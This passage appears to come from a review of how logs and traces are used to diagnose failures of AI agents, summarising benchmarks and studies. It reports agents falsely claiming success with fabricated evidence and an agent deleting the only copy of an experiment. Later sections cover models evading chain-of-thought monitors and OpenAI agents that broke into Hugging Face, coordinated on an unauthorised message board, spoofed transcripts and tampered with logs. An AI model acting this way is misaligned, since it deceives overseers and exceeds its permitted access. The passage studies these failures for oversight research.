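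In one run, an agent tried to enter a code repository at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built a website in the wrong directory and received its first error message at step 23, when it tried to save the work to the repository. Reading error messages more carefully would not help in runs like this one, because the evidence arrives late. The agent would have had to check which directory it was in. But late evidence can't explain all of Wang and colleagues' cases, because in 32 runs the evidence was present from the start.

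Many agents misused the signals they did receive. After a run had become unrecoverable, 24% of agents spent most of their remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. This took a median of 21 steps and accounted for 39% of all wasted work. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, usually at or after the point where the run became unrecoverable. The logs of these runs therefore mix false evidence of success with the real evidence of failure.

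### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) also included both successes and failures among the 2,518 runs they collected in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. LLM judges then read the agent's later reasoning to decide whether the agent ever acknowledged that mistake.

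After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs failed to solve the task. Agents never noticed the mistake in 38.5% of cases. Those that noticed it had usually seen an error message. Without one, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents notice injected error messages far more often than plausible wrong values, though here the agents made the mistakes themselves.

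Agents did not always recover more often in the types of task where they noticed more of their mistakes. In software engineering, they overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. Tests expose bugs that the agent's reasoning has missed and confirm when they are fixed. The terminal tasks offered less such feedback, so an agent could know that something was wrong without finding a fix that worked.

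This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, including difficulty. Rahman and colleagues call their results on recovery and noticing "directional", and the paper still has placeholders for some of the supporting analysis. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the pattern doesn't describe these.

Responding to an error message can also make things worse. In one of their runs, an agent received the message "No space left on device" and deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the task as solved. A study that selects failed runs by score would leave this run out.

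### Why evidence goes unused

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) report in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* that scientific agents ignore evidence in 68% of their reasoning traces, a figure that is often quoted. They ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains, but the 68% comes from a smaller sample of these runs, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled. In a check on 25 traces, human and LLM labels agreed 95.7% of the time.

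Ríos-García and colleagues counted a trace if the agent obtained a result and continued without using it. The result didn't have to contradict anything, so this category is much broader than Wang and colleagues' unused evidence. Such traces also don't closely correspond to failure. Their rate was highest, at 82%, in domains where the agent follows a set workflow, and agents got some of their best scores there. The rate was 60% in domains that require testing hypotheses, where agents did worse. Many unused results in the workflow tasks were probably routine output that the agent could safely ignore.

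Their other measures bear more directly on whether agents use counterevidence. Only 26% of traces showed an agent revising a belief because a result refuted it, and 71% showed no change in belief. An advantage of these figures is that the researchers chose traces to balance domains, models and difficulty, not because the runs had failed.

Agents can also overlook information that would help them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports on coding agents that came across a solution to their task in the environment and didn't use it. An LLM judge checked whether these agents had considered the solution and rejected it. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, more than 96% of these agents never mentioned the solution. Like Kraishan's judge, this one could assess only what the agents wrote, but the result resembles the 41 runs in which agents never mentioned the evidence against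 their error.

How the harness delivers a result to the model can affect whether the agent uses it. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the report directly, cut to a fixed length, while others had to use an outline to look things up in a file. Both groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the outline group gave it as their answer less often. The simulator wrote the relevant value in more than one place, and the answer depended on which copy the agent read. A log of such a run would show that the agent produced the correct value, even though the agent may never have read it.

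### Which safeguards might have helped

For each of the 95 runs, Wang and colleagues' annotator listed every type of safeguard that could have observed the error and reached the affected state, then chose the most direct one. The table gives the number of runs for seven of the eleven types.

| Safeguard | Could have reached the error | Most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 70 | 11 |
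| Task contract that fixes the goal and limits in advance | 64 | 17 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule that stops stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

A recorded source was the most direct safeguard in more runs than any other because it would have blocked many of the fabrications. Checkpoints were the most direct safeguard in few runs, although the annotator judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35. A checkpoint can't detect an error, so something else has to trigger the restore. In another 56 runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, and the restored agent would have repeated it.

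Nobody re-ran the agents with any of these safeguards, so the ranking is only an LLM's opinion about what might have worked. Ranking the independent judge first is especially doubtful, because it assumes that a judge with access to the evidence would recognize it. In a similar test, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the opening part of a run, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already become unrecoverable. The model caught 18.2% of the runs that had when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. Its alarms were correct 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than one failure in ten before the run became unrecoverable.

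The improvement from adding the requirements supports ranking the task contract second. Detection rose from 3% to 22% for errors in which the agent had neglected a stated requirement, but only from 38% to 42% for errors caused by the environment, which tend to be visible in the agent's behaviour.

Rahman and colleagues found that judges also make many mistakes with complete logs. On software engineering runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32%. Training helped more than size, as their own judge, Scout, has only 4 billion parameters but was trained on human-labelled runs. When Scout chose among several attempts at each Terminal-Bench 2.0 task, 90.2% of its choices succeeded, compared with 84.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices and 81.8% for single attempts by Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Scout's training runs involved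 similar terminal tasks, and its advantage on SWE-bench was much smaller. Choosing the best of several finished runs is also easier than rescuing one in progress, where the agent must still drop the belief that caused its error.

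## How agents use logs when asked to diagnose a fault

The judges in the previous sections received a log and had to find the fault in it. An agent investigating a fault in another program has more freedom, because it can search the log or skip it, read the source code, and rerun the program. Most evidence about such agents concerns ordinary software and data pipelines, where the logs come from servers and databases rather than other agents.

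Findings about how agents search server logs probably apply to agent traces too, because both are often too long to read in full and the investigator has to choose what to look at. Findings about causes are harder to transfer. In ordinary software, the cause is usually a piece of code, and the same input will often trigger it again. In an agent system, the cause may be a single model output that would be different on the next run.

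### Finding the faulty code in a distributed system

In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across several machines. The agent received a bug report, any logs that came with it, and the source code from before the fix. It had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Three people labelled the correct blocks for each bug, using the historical fix as a guide. The median block is four lines long, and 55 of the bugs involve more than one block.

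The best agent used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Averaged over three attempts per bug, it found 86.1% of the faulty files and 72.6% of the faulty blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 found 71.8% of the blocks, and the older o4-mini found 42.1%. The agents also flagged a lot of sound code, and fewer than half of the blocks Astra flagged were faulty.

Only 20 of the 120 reports came with logs, so these scores mostly measure how well an agent works from a description and the code. Among bugs without a usable stack trace (the list of function calls in progress at a crash), Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function and 65.6% when it named no faulty function, file or class. Bugs with vague reports may also be harder for other reasons, so the missing name may not account for the whole difference.

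A wrong diagnosis can do harm when another agent relies on it. In a small trial with six bugs, a repair agent edited the faulty block in 2 of 18 attempts without a diagnosis, 9 of 18 with a good one, and none of 18 with a bad one.

### An exception that some runs missed

One of the bugs with logs comes from ZooKeeper, a service that keeps shared data consistent across a group of machines. One machine's log contained the decisive clue, a `BufferUnderflowException`, which a program throws when it tries to read more data than a buffer holds. Agents opened this log early in both successful and failed runs. In the successful runs, they searched it for the word "Exception". In the failed runs, they looked at particular line numbers or searched for terms related to leader election, the process by which the machines choose a coordinator, so they found other, temporary errors and never saw the exception.

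Jiang and colleagues compare two runs of Hunyuan3. In one, the model searched for election states, moved on to the code that manages connections, and mistakenly blamed that code. In the other, it searched for errors and exceptions, opened the code that receives messages, and found the fault.

This fault was overt, but an explicit error helps only if the investigator retrieves the line it is on. In AgentChaosBench, where detectors recognized nearly every tool failure, the compact view showed the detector every span at once. An agent that searches a large log with its own queries may never see the relevant line. One bug doesn't show how often agents miss such errors, but a search for error terms takes almost no effort and would have found this one.

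### Narrowing the search too early

Another ZooKeeper bug left one machine with different data from the others after a restart. The main cause was in the server's shutdown code, which kept old data in memory, but the bug report repeatedly mentions leader election and the quorum (the majority of machines that must agree). Many agents searched only the directory for quorum code, where no keyword could lead them to the shutdown code, and they ended up with a coherent explanation of the wrong mechanism.

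Jiang and colleagues call this tunnel vision and tried to measure it in 124 runs, 103 of which used the same harness. They counted a run as a "late recovery" if the final diagnosis included neither of the first two source files the agent opened. Only 26 runs qualified, including 9 of the 80 successful ones. They take this as a sign that agents rarely revise their first hypothesis.

These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because an agent that opens the right file first has no reason to change direction. They also imply that agents moved on to other files in 17 of the 44 failed runs, so they changed direction more often in failed runs than in successful ones. The evidence for tunnel vision is the other 27 failed runs, in which the agent's final answer still included a file it had opened at the start. Some of those agents may have had the right file but picked the wrong lines.

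An agent's choice of early search terms can also lead it to different diagnoses on different attempts. Astra's coverage of the faulty blocks varied by more than 20 percentage points between attempts for 14 of the 120 bugs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's did for 36. However, taking the best attempt at each bug would raise the score of Astra, the strongest agent, only from 72.6% to 76.5%. Most of its misses recurred on every attempt, so running it repeatedly would not solve the problem.

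### Whether the agents needed the log

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) tested agents on data pipelines, which turn raw records into tables and reports through a series of steps. In one example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million because a table several steps earlier supplies the previous day's exchange rates. Like the furniture dealer's stale price, this fault raises no error. The agent has to name the faulty object, and it can inspect tables, run queries, read code and logs, and trace which tables depend on which.

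Kwok and colleagues injected one fault into each pipeline. Seven proprietary models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, named the right object in 48% of runs on average, with individual scores from 20% to 69%.

A separate experiment with three older models removed the build and test log, along with a list of recent changes. The prompt still described the failing test precisely. The table shows how often agents read the log when they had it, and how often they named the right object with and without it.

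| Model | Read the log | Correct with log | Correct without log |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5% | 11% | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43% | 19% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 43% | 42% |

GPT-4o mini rarely read the log, so removing it could not have made much difference. GPT-5 read it in most runs and did equally well without it. But with only about 85 runs per condition, a real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected.

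The control shows that the rest of the log added little once the agent knew which test had failed, because the agent could work backwards from there through the tables and code. But the failing test is exactly what an investigator would look for in the log, and the prompt had already supplied it, so the result doesn't show that agents can diagnose faults without a log.

Another control removed the log and also replaced the precise symptom with a general category. GPT-5 mini's correct answers fell from 7 of 20 runs to 2 of 20. The sample is small, and the drop could come from the vaguer symptom, the missing log or both. Neither control paired a vague symptom with an available log. That combination would be the most informative because the agent would have to find the failing test by itself, and it is the closest to the position of a monitor that starts without a complaint.

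In DistDebug-Bench, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the text of 66 reports that did not contain the exact name of a faulty file or function, and withheld the code. From the reports alone, the model named 43% of the faulty files, compared with 76% when it could read the code. It may have used class names in the reports or its general knowledge of the well-known systems they describe.

### Answers taken from the error message

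Kwok and colleagues also checked whether agents had looked at the evidence for their answers. They counted a correct answer as unsupported if the agent had inspected fewer than half the objects on a known path between the fault and its symptom. On average, 18% of each model's correct answers were unsupported.

All 75 of these answers came from the 326 correct diagnoses of faults with an explicit failure, such as a failed test, and none from the 105 correct diagnoses of faults that only made a value wrong. Without an error message, an agent apparently had to follow the data back to its source to diagnose the fault.

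The effect was largest for renamed columns, where the build error contains the name of the missing column. In a pilot study, GPT-5 identified all of these faults, but 92% of its runs counted as unsupported. Kwok and colleagues call such answers lucky guesses. That is harsh, since reading the column's name in an error message is a reasonable way to find the fault. But relying on the error message becomes a problem when the error appears far from its cause, as it did in ZooKeeper's quorum code.

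The same pilot suggests that subtle faults are less of an obstacle once an agent has been told what looks wrong. GPT-5 found 83% of the faults with explicit failures and 78% of those without. The weaker GPT-4o mini found 26% of the first kind and none of the second. The pilot had only 60 runs per model, and every agent began with a description of the symptom. The gap therefore reflects how well the agents could locate faults, not whether they would have noticed the wrong values themselves.

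### Incident reports that agents did not open

The agents in *DataTrace* could also read an incident tracker, where users of the data had described what looked wrong. In the runs that tested how much the log mattered, these reports pointed to the affected area but did not reveal the cause. With the log available, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini never opened the tracker, and GPT-5 opened it in 3 of 86 runs. Agents opened it about as rarely when the log was removed, so the log's convenience does not explain why they skipped the reports.

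In an earlier set of runs, one report recorded that the link to the account table was not populated. GPT-5 examined four code files and five tables, and identified the right type of fault but the wrong object. Unlike the agents in the previous section, which ignored evidence they had received, GPT-5 never opened the report, although it had a tool for doing so.

When Kwok and colleagues mentioned the tracker in the prompt and required agents to trace the problem upstream, GPT-5 mini opened the tracker in every run, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 71%. GPT-4o mini opened it in 24% of runs and went from no correct answers to 14%. Because the prompt changed two things, the improvement may come partly from the requirement to trace upstream. Still, agents had neglected the tracker mostly because of the default prompt, so a team that wants an agent to consult a particular log should name it in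 the instructions.

Agents sometimes read the right document and still misdiagnosed the fault. In ten cases based on real complaints, only the report stated what the user wanted, and every agent read it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also inspected everything on the path to the fault in every run, but they blamed the wrong object in 30% and 55% of runs, respectively.

Kwok and colleagues ran these tracker tests on older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But the seven newer models still read selectively. On the main benchmark, none of them looked at a query plan (the database's description of how it will carry out a query) in more than 12% of runs.

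### Running the program instead of stepping through it

An investigator can also produce evidence that no existing log contains. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) gave agents two ways to do this in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?* The agent could write and run a short script, such as one that calls the faulty program with a chosen input. Or it could use an interactive debugger, which pauses the program at a chosen line, advances it step by step and shows its variables.

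The researchers put 610 single-line faults into 144 short Python programs and made 3,022 rewritten versions that looked different but behaved the same. Each agent received a program and a description of its intended behavior, and had to name the faulty line. Agents either had no access to these tools, could choose to use them, or were told to use them. The table gives the results for the rewritten programs.

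| | Luna 6 | Sol 6.1 | Qwen 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without tools | 96.7% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Correct with optional tools | 98.2% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Correct when told to use tools | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Used the debugger when optional | 0.3% | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Ran only scripts when optional | 11.8% | 98.4% | 93.6% |

When they could either run the program or step through it, Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 nearly always ran it and almost never stepped through it. Luna 6 did neither in 87.9% of runs. Most scripts called the faulty program and printed its output so that the agent could compare it with what it expected. Between 1% and 26% of the scripts, depending on the model, checked the result automatically.

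Luna 6 got most of the benefit of running scripts when the tools were optional, and it used far fewer tokens. It gained 1.5 percentage points with optional tools and 2.1 when it had to use them, but the requirement raised its average use from 3,300 tokens per run to 55,000. Qwen 3.8 gained 1.3 points either way. It ran more scripts on the programs where tools helped most, which suggests that it was somewhat able to detect when reading the code was not enough.

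These results come from unusually easy conditions. The original programs had a median length of 8 to 19 lines, depending on their difficulty, and the prompt told the agent that each contained exactly one bug. The agents had little room to improve on reading the code alone, and they had no existing log to compare with a new test. Daxerer and colleagues therefore show which kind of new evidence agents prefer, but not whether an agent with a large log would do better to search it or run the program again.

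### Rewriting the log after each run

A log contains only what a developer decided to record before anyone knew about the fault. Developers often have to revise that decision. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ReLog*, examined ten Apache software projects and found that developers had changed more than 20% of the logging statements in each project at least once. ReLog automates this revision for a program with a failure that can be reproduced:

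1. It runs the program and records how it fails. A language model then inserts logging statements near the code that seems relevant.
2. If the new statements prevent the program from compiling, the model corrects them without touching the original code.
3. ReLog runs the program again. An LLM judge checks whether the log shows the path the program took, the important values along the way, and how they led to the failure.
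4. If something is missing, the judge describes it, a model rewrites the statements, and the program runs again.

A diagnosing model then receives the final log. On 311 Java bugs, where it could also read the faulty code, the model detected bugs with an F1 score of 0.520, compared with about 0.45 for the best competing method, and repaired 97 of them. On 225 bugs where it had only the log and the code that called the faulty part, its F1 score was 0.408, compared with about 0.35.

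According to Wang and colleagues, both the repeated rewriting and the feedback from running the program contributed to these gains. Even with a log written for the purpose, the diagnosing model repaired fewer than a third of the bugs. ReLog also needs a known failure to start from, so it can help explain a fault but not detect one. Wang and colleagues intend it for debugging away from live systems.

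*Inquest* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to guide the agent's search. A procedure could in principle prevent an omission like the one in ZooKeeper by requiring the agent to search for exceptions. Jiang and colleagues suggested but did not test related measures, such as keeping separate evidence for each hypothesis and having a second agent check whether the diagnosis explains the whole failure.

### Testing a guess about an agent's failure

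New tests are harder to run on agent systems, whose runs vary and can have side effects. But an investigator doesn't always have to repeat the whole run. Jiang and colleagues observed that agents diagnosing faults sometimes gave up on testing because they tried to reproduce an entire incident when a small check of one part would have been more practical.

In the furniture dealer's case, an investigator who suspects that `get_price` reads an old copy of the price list could run such a check by adding a test item to the current list, changing its price, and calling the tool once. If the old price comes back, the tool is not reading the current list. The test requires neither the language model nor a customer, and it tells the investigator something that rereading the trace could not.

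## What the log leaves out or misstates

The furniture dealer's investigator has to test `get_price` because the trace doesn't show which copy of the price list the tool read. A reader who knows a field is missing can look for the answer elsewhere. It is worse when a log only looks complete, because the reader may blame the wrong agent or believe that work was done when it wasn't.

### The input to each step

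The attribution dataset Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the input it received. Suppose one agent finds a fact and a second agent does not use it. The second agent may have overlooked the fact, or the harness may never have passed it on. These faults need different repairs, but they can leave the same messages in the log. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When cases (about 39 runs), a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone.

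The researchers built a new dataset, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs with fuller logs. Of these, 176 come from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, the two systems behind Who&When, and 44 from the coding agent SWE-Agent. To capture the inputs, they placed a proxy between the agents and the language model. It forwards each request and keeps a copy of the request and the reply. Each log also has metadata on the system, including the agents' roles, prompts and tools, and the system's code.

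Three experts labelled the component and step responsible for each failure. Their initial, independent labels agreed moderately well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They looked for the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. If a verifier later in the run should have caught a mistake but missed it, they blamed the verifier. This definition of the responsible step differs from Who&When's, so scores on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

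To measure what the extra fields contribute, Chen and colleagues removed them from the same runs. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, working as an agent that could look up individual steps. It also had the correct answer to each task or, for the SWE-Agent runs, the software test results.

| Log given to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 57% | 23% |
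| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports a 76% improvement in step accuracy, but that figure is relative, and the absolute gain is 13 percentage points. Removing the inputs lowers accuracy by 11 points and removing the metadata lowers it by 7, but removing both lowers it by only 13, presumably because the inputs and the metadata both contain the agents' prompts.

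Missing inputs therefore explain part of the poor results on Who&When, but even with the complete log, GPT-4o named the right step in only 30% of cases. Letting it also re-run the system from a suspected step and watch the next three steps raised its accuracy only to 33%. The timing of the fault made a larger difference. In the Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% for faults in the first third of the run and 52% for faults in the last third. A newer model might make better use of the complete logs.

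Recording inputs also means storing the sensitive material that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Chen and colleagues suggest that anyone releasing such logs could replace sensitive text with a hash, a short code computed from the text. A reader could then check whether two agents received the same text but couldn't read the text itself.

### Steps and results that the log cuts off

A proxy in front of the model records only the traffic that passes through it. Some systems in these datasets have a component called ComputerTerminal, which runs code from the previous step without calling a model. The proxy would capture that code's output only if the harness included it in a later request. TraceElephant therefore records tool calls only where the proxy could capture them. The Captain-Agent logs in Who&When leave out how the system chose the next agent to speak, so a reader can see that the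 wrong agent took a task but not why.

Shortened results can also mislead readers, because the harness and the log may shorten the same result differently. Suppose the dealer's price tool returns the price followed by the date of the price list, and the log keeps only the first 40 characters. The reader sees the price without the date and concludes that the agent could not have detected the stale price, although the agent had the date in its input. If instead the harness cuts the date before passing the result to the model, and the log stores the full result, the reader concludes that the agent ignored a date it never received. Studies of unused evidence must distinguish these cases, which they can do if the log records the exact model input.

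### Logging code that agents write

Coding agents now write some of the logging statements that determine what an ordinary program records. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) compared 4,550 code changes by agents with 3,276 by people in the same open-source projects. Agents added, altered or removed logging statements in a smaller share of their changes than people did in 45 of the 77 projects they could analyse, and in a larger share in 29.

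Agents placed error messages much as people did, but in some projects they logged less of the program's normal operation. People wrote noticeably more log statements inside loops in about a third of the projects, and more messages at the INFO level, which programs use for routine events, in about a quarter. Some of the missing INFO messages seem to be confirmations that an operation had completed. These routine records matter most for subtle faults. If a loop should process 400 records but stops at 380 without an error, a count logged inside the loop would show the shortfall.

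Asking agents for more logging did not reliably help. Agents followed 5 of the 15 logging requests that came with a specific task, and the paper's headline figure of 67% non-compliance matches only this group. Another 36 code changes fell under standing instructions to add logs, written in project-wide files, and agents complied in 3. That low rate is hard to interpret, because the agent may not have received the file, and a general rule such as "log all errors" doesn't require a new log statement in every change.

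Logging by human developers is also an unreliable standard. According to Ouatiti and colleagues, an earlier study by Yuan and colleagues found that many failures in distributed systems left no log entry.

### When only the final text survives

When someone copies an agent system's answer into an email or report, the log of which agent wrote which part stays on a server or disappears. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes implicit execution tracing, a way to recover from the text itself which agent wrote each part.

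The method gives each agent a secret key and uses it to leave a statistical pattern in the agent's choice of words:

1. Before a language model writes each token, it assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The agent's key, together with the preceding token, determines a shuffled order of the vocabulary.
2. The system slightly raises or lowers each score according to the token's place in that order, and the model picks a token from the adjusted scores. The change is too small to force any particular word.
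3. An auditor who holds all the keys later repeats the shuffling for each agent and checks whether the text favours the tokens that the agent's key would have raised.

A single token proves almost nothing, so the auditor averages over a window of w tokens. If x_j(a) measures how well token j fits the key of agent a, the score for the window that starts at token t is

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + x_{t+1}(a) + … + x_{t+w−1}(a)]

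The average is clearly positive for the agent that wrote the passage and close to zero for the others. When the highest-scoring agent changes, the auditor marks a boundary between authors.

In tests with four to six agents and 64-token windows, this method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had only the unmarked text, managed at most 32%. A statistical method also beat the language models without a hidden signal, reaching 73% to 77% by comparing unmarked passages with a prototype for each agent. Two older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, reached 74% to 84%. The new method was also better than these three at recovering which agents followed one another.

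Nian and colleagues also tested whether recovering the agents' identities helps with failure attribution. They removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which agent and step had caused the failure. When the model read the whole log at once, its accuracy for the agent fell from 54% to 4%, and the recovered identities brought it back to 24%. A large drop is almost inevitable in this test, because a model can hardly name the right agent when every agent has the same label. Accuracy for the step hardly changed, at 12.5% with names, 9.7% without them and 10.7% with the recovered identities.

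The method works only if every agent's operator cooperates and the auditor has the keys. Rewriting also weakens the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five points, and so did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. In many agent systems, the last agent rewrites everything before the user sees it, so the signal would mostly identify that agent.

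More fundamentally, the agent that wrote a sentence may not have caused the error in it. The dealer's sales agent wrote "The chairs cost €4,720", and a perfect audit would attribute the sentence to that agent, although the fault was in the price tool. The sentence is also far shorter than the 64-token window.

### The version that ran

A log can identify the agent and the tool but omit which version of each was running. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes the problems this gap caused for the operator of a live stock-trading system. While the system was trading, language-model agents wrote most of the changes to its code under human direction.

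Between March and June 2026, the account lost 14.8% while the CSI300, an index of large Chinese companies, gained 5.7%. From July to September, the account gained 15.2% while the index fell 12.5%. The code and settings changed repeatedly during the losses, and the system did not fully record which version produced each recommendation. The available records therefore can't show that the same model was running in both periods, so the results may not reflect one model recovering from an unfavourable market. The records include the date of each code change, but a change may take effect days later, or never.

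Liu and Chen define when records settle a question. Let H be the set of all histories that are consistent with every surviving record. The records settle a claim C if H is not empty and

C(h₁) = C(h₂) for every pair of histories h₁ and h₂ in H

In March 2026, for example, a code change altered how the system looked up the models behind its predictions. Suppose the surviving records include a recommendation, the resulting trades and the loss they made, but not which version of the lookup code ran. Either version could then have produced the recommendation. A run record linking it to the new code would settle that, but it wouldn't show that the old code would have avoided the loss, because there is no outcome from the old code to compare.

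Liu and Chen propose giving each recommendation an identifier that leads to a specific run, and from there to fixed copies of the code, settings, model and input data. A pointer to the "latest" version would not work because its target changes. They also propose linking each trade to a recommendation, since the operator sometimes bought a different stock from the one the system suggested. They have not tested whether these links improve diagnosis, and their evidence comes from their own system.

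For the furniture dealer, the equivalent would be a field in span 3 that identifies which copy of the price list `get_price` read. With that field, the investigator could have found the stale copy without a test. OpenTelemetry's `chat` span already has a field for the model that responded, but other parts of the system can change too.

The trading records also show how easily a reader can mistake a proposed change for one that was made. A language model that reviewed the system proposed changing a setting that, in the mode then in use, did not control what the change was meant to adjust. A separate note records that the proposal was skipped, but someone who read only the model's output might have looked for the change's effects.

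### Checking what an agent says it did

Agents also claim to have completed work they never did, as Zhao and colleagues found in failed Terminal-Bench runs. A reader can often check such a claim against the rest of the log. If an agent writes that it ran the tests but the log has no matching tool call, the claim is probably false. This check works only if the log records every tool call, because otherwise the tests may have run without being logged.

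An agent's reasons are harder to check than its tool calls because there is no independent record to compare them with. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called the chain of thought, and a log may include it. This text is best treated as testimony, which may be true and useful but may also leave out what actually drove the action. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026), several OpenAI researchers co-signed a paper in mid-2025 that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

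One reason to trust models' written reasoning was that they seemed unable to control it. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes a study OpenAI published in March 2026, in which 13 models mostly failed to follow simple instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. Six months later, this reason was much weaker. The news site Forkast reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% on this kind of control and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 60.9%. A high score shows that a model can control its reasoning when asked, but doesn't show that it does so unprompted.

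When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it warned that its tests showed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, The Stack reports in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026). The system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output doesn't fully explain the decrease.

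OpenAI qualifies the warning in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which reports the company's own tests of the model. The evidence that Astra could evade a monitor comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told it to. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

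The cause of the decrease is uncertain. Forkast links it to the model's architecture, which reportedly runs the same internal layers several times before producing each token, so more of the computation happens without being written out as text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed by this design because they feared that other companies would copy it and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor.

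Because of the decrease, the absence of anything suspicious in the chain of thought is weaker evidence of good conduct with Astra than with earlier models, though it was never proof. An explicit statement that the agent is breaking a rule is still strong evidence of a violation.

### Reading the logs of about 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the research organisation Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their investigation, published as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), tested how much a very large set of logs can establish.

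The logs showed that the agents had not worked alone. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, says that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 agents took part in the attack.

Three people could not have read all of this closely in six days, since each would have had to cover almost 3,900 messages a day. They used AI systems to help. In a thread reproduced by The Code, one of the investigators writes that they had no strong reason to think these systems would try to undermine the work. The findings partly depend on the assumption that the systems did not. The investigator says the team could map the overall story and get a fairly good aggregate picture of the agents' reasoning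 on some important topics, such as whether the agents knew their actions were undesired.

The logs were less reliable as evidence about individual agents. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. If those transcripts are typical, a conclusion based on a single transcript has about a one in fourteen chance of relying on a spoofed one, while a pattern across hundreds of transcripts would probably hold. Greenblatt also reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, so a log is stronger evidence if the agents it describes cannot write to it.

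Most outsiders can't check this against the logs, because the investigators read them on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could also redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

Other questions would remain open even with perfect transcripts. METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Investigators would have to run new experiments with the same models to answer the first question, and would need the models' training records to answer the second, because the training took place before any of these logs began.

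## Silent failures in agent systems that run for months

The investigators at OpenAI searched the logs for an attack they knew had happened. When an agent system runs every day for months, a fault may occur without anyone knowing to look for it. A later step can even turn an error message into an ordinary message to the user.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents failures of this kind in a personal assistant that has run on a single Mac since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs collect material, process about 1,100 stored notes and send digests to the user over chat apps. Wu owns the system and operates it with help from Anthropic's Claude, which also drafted the paper. The assistant itself runs on other models, mainly a version of Qwen3.

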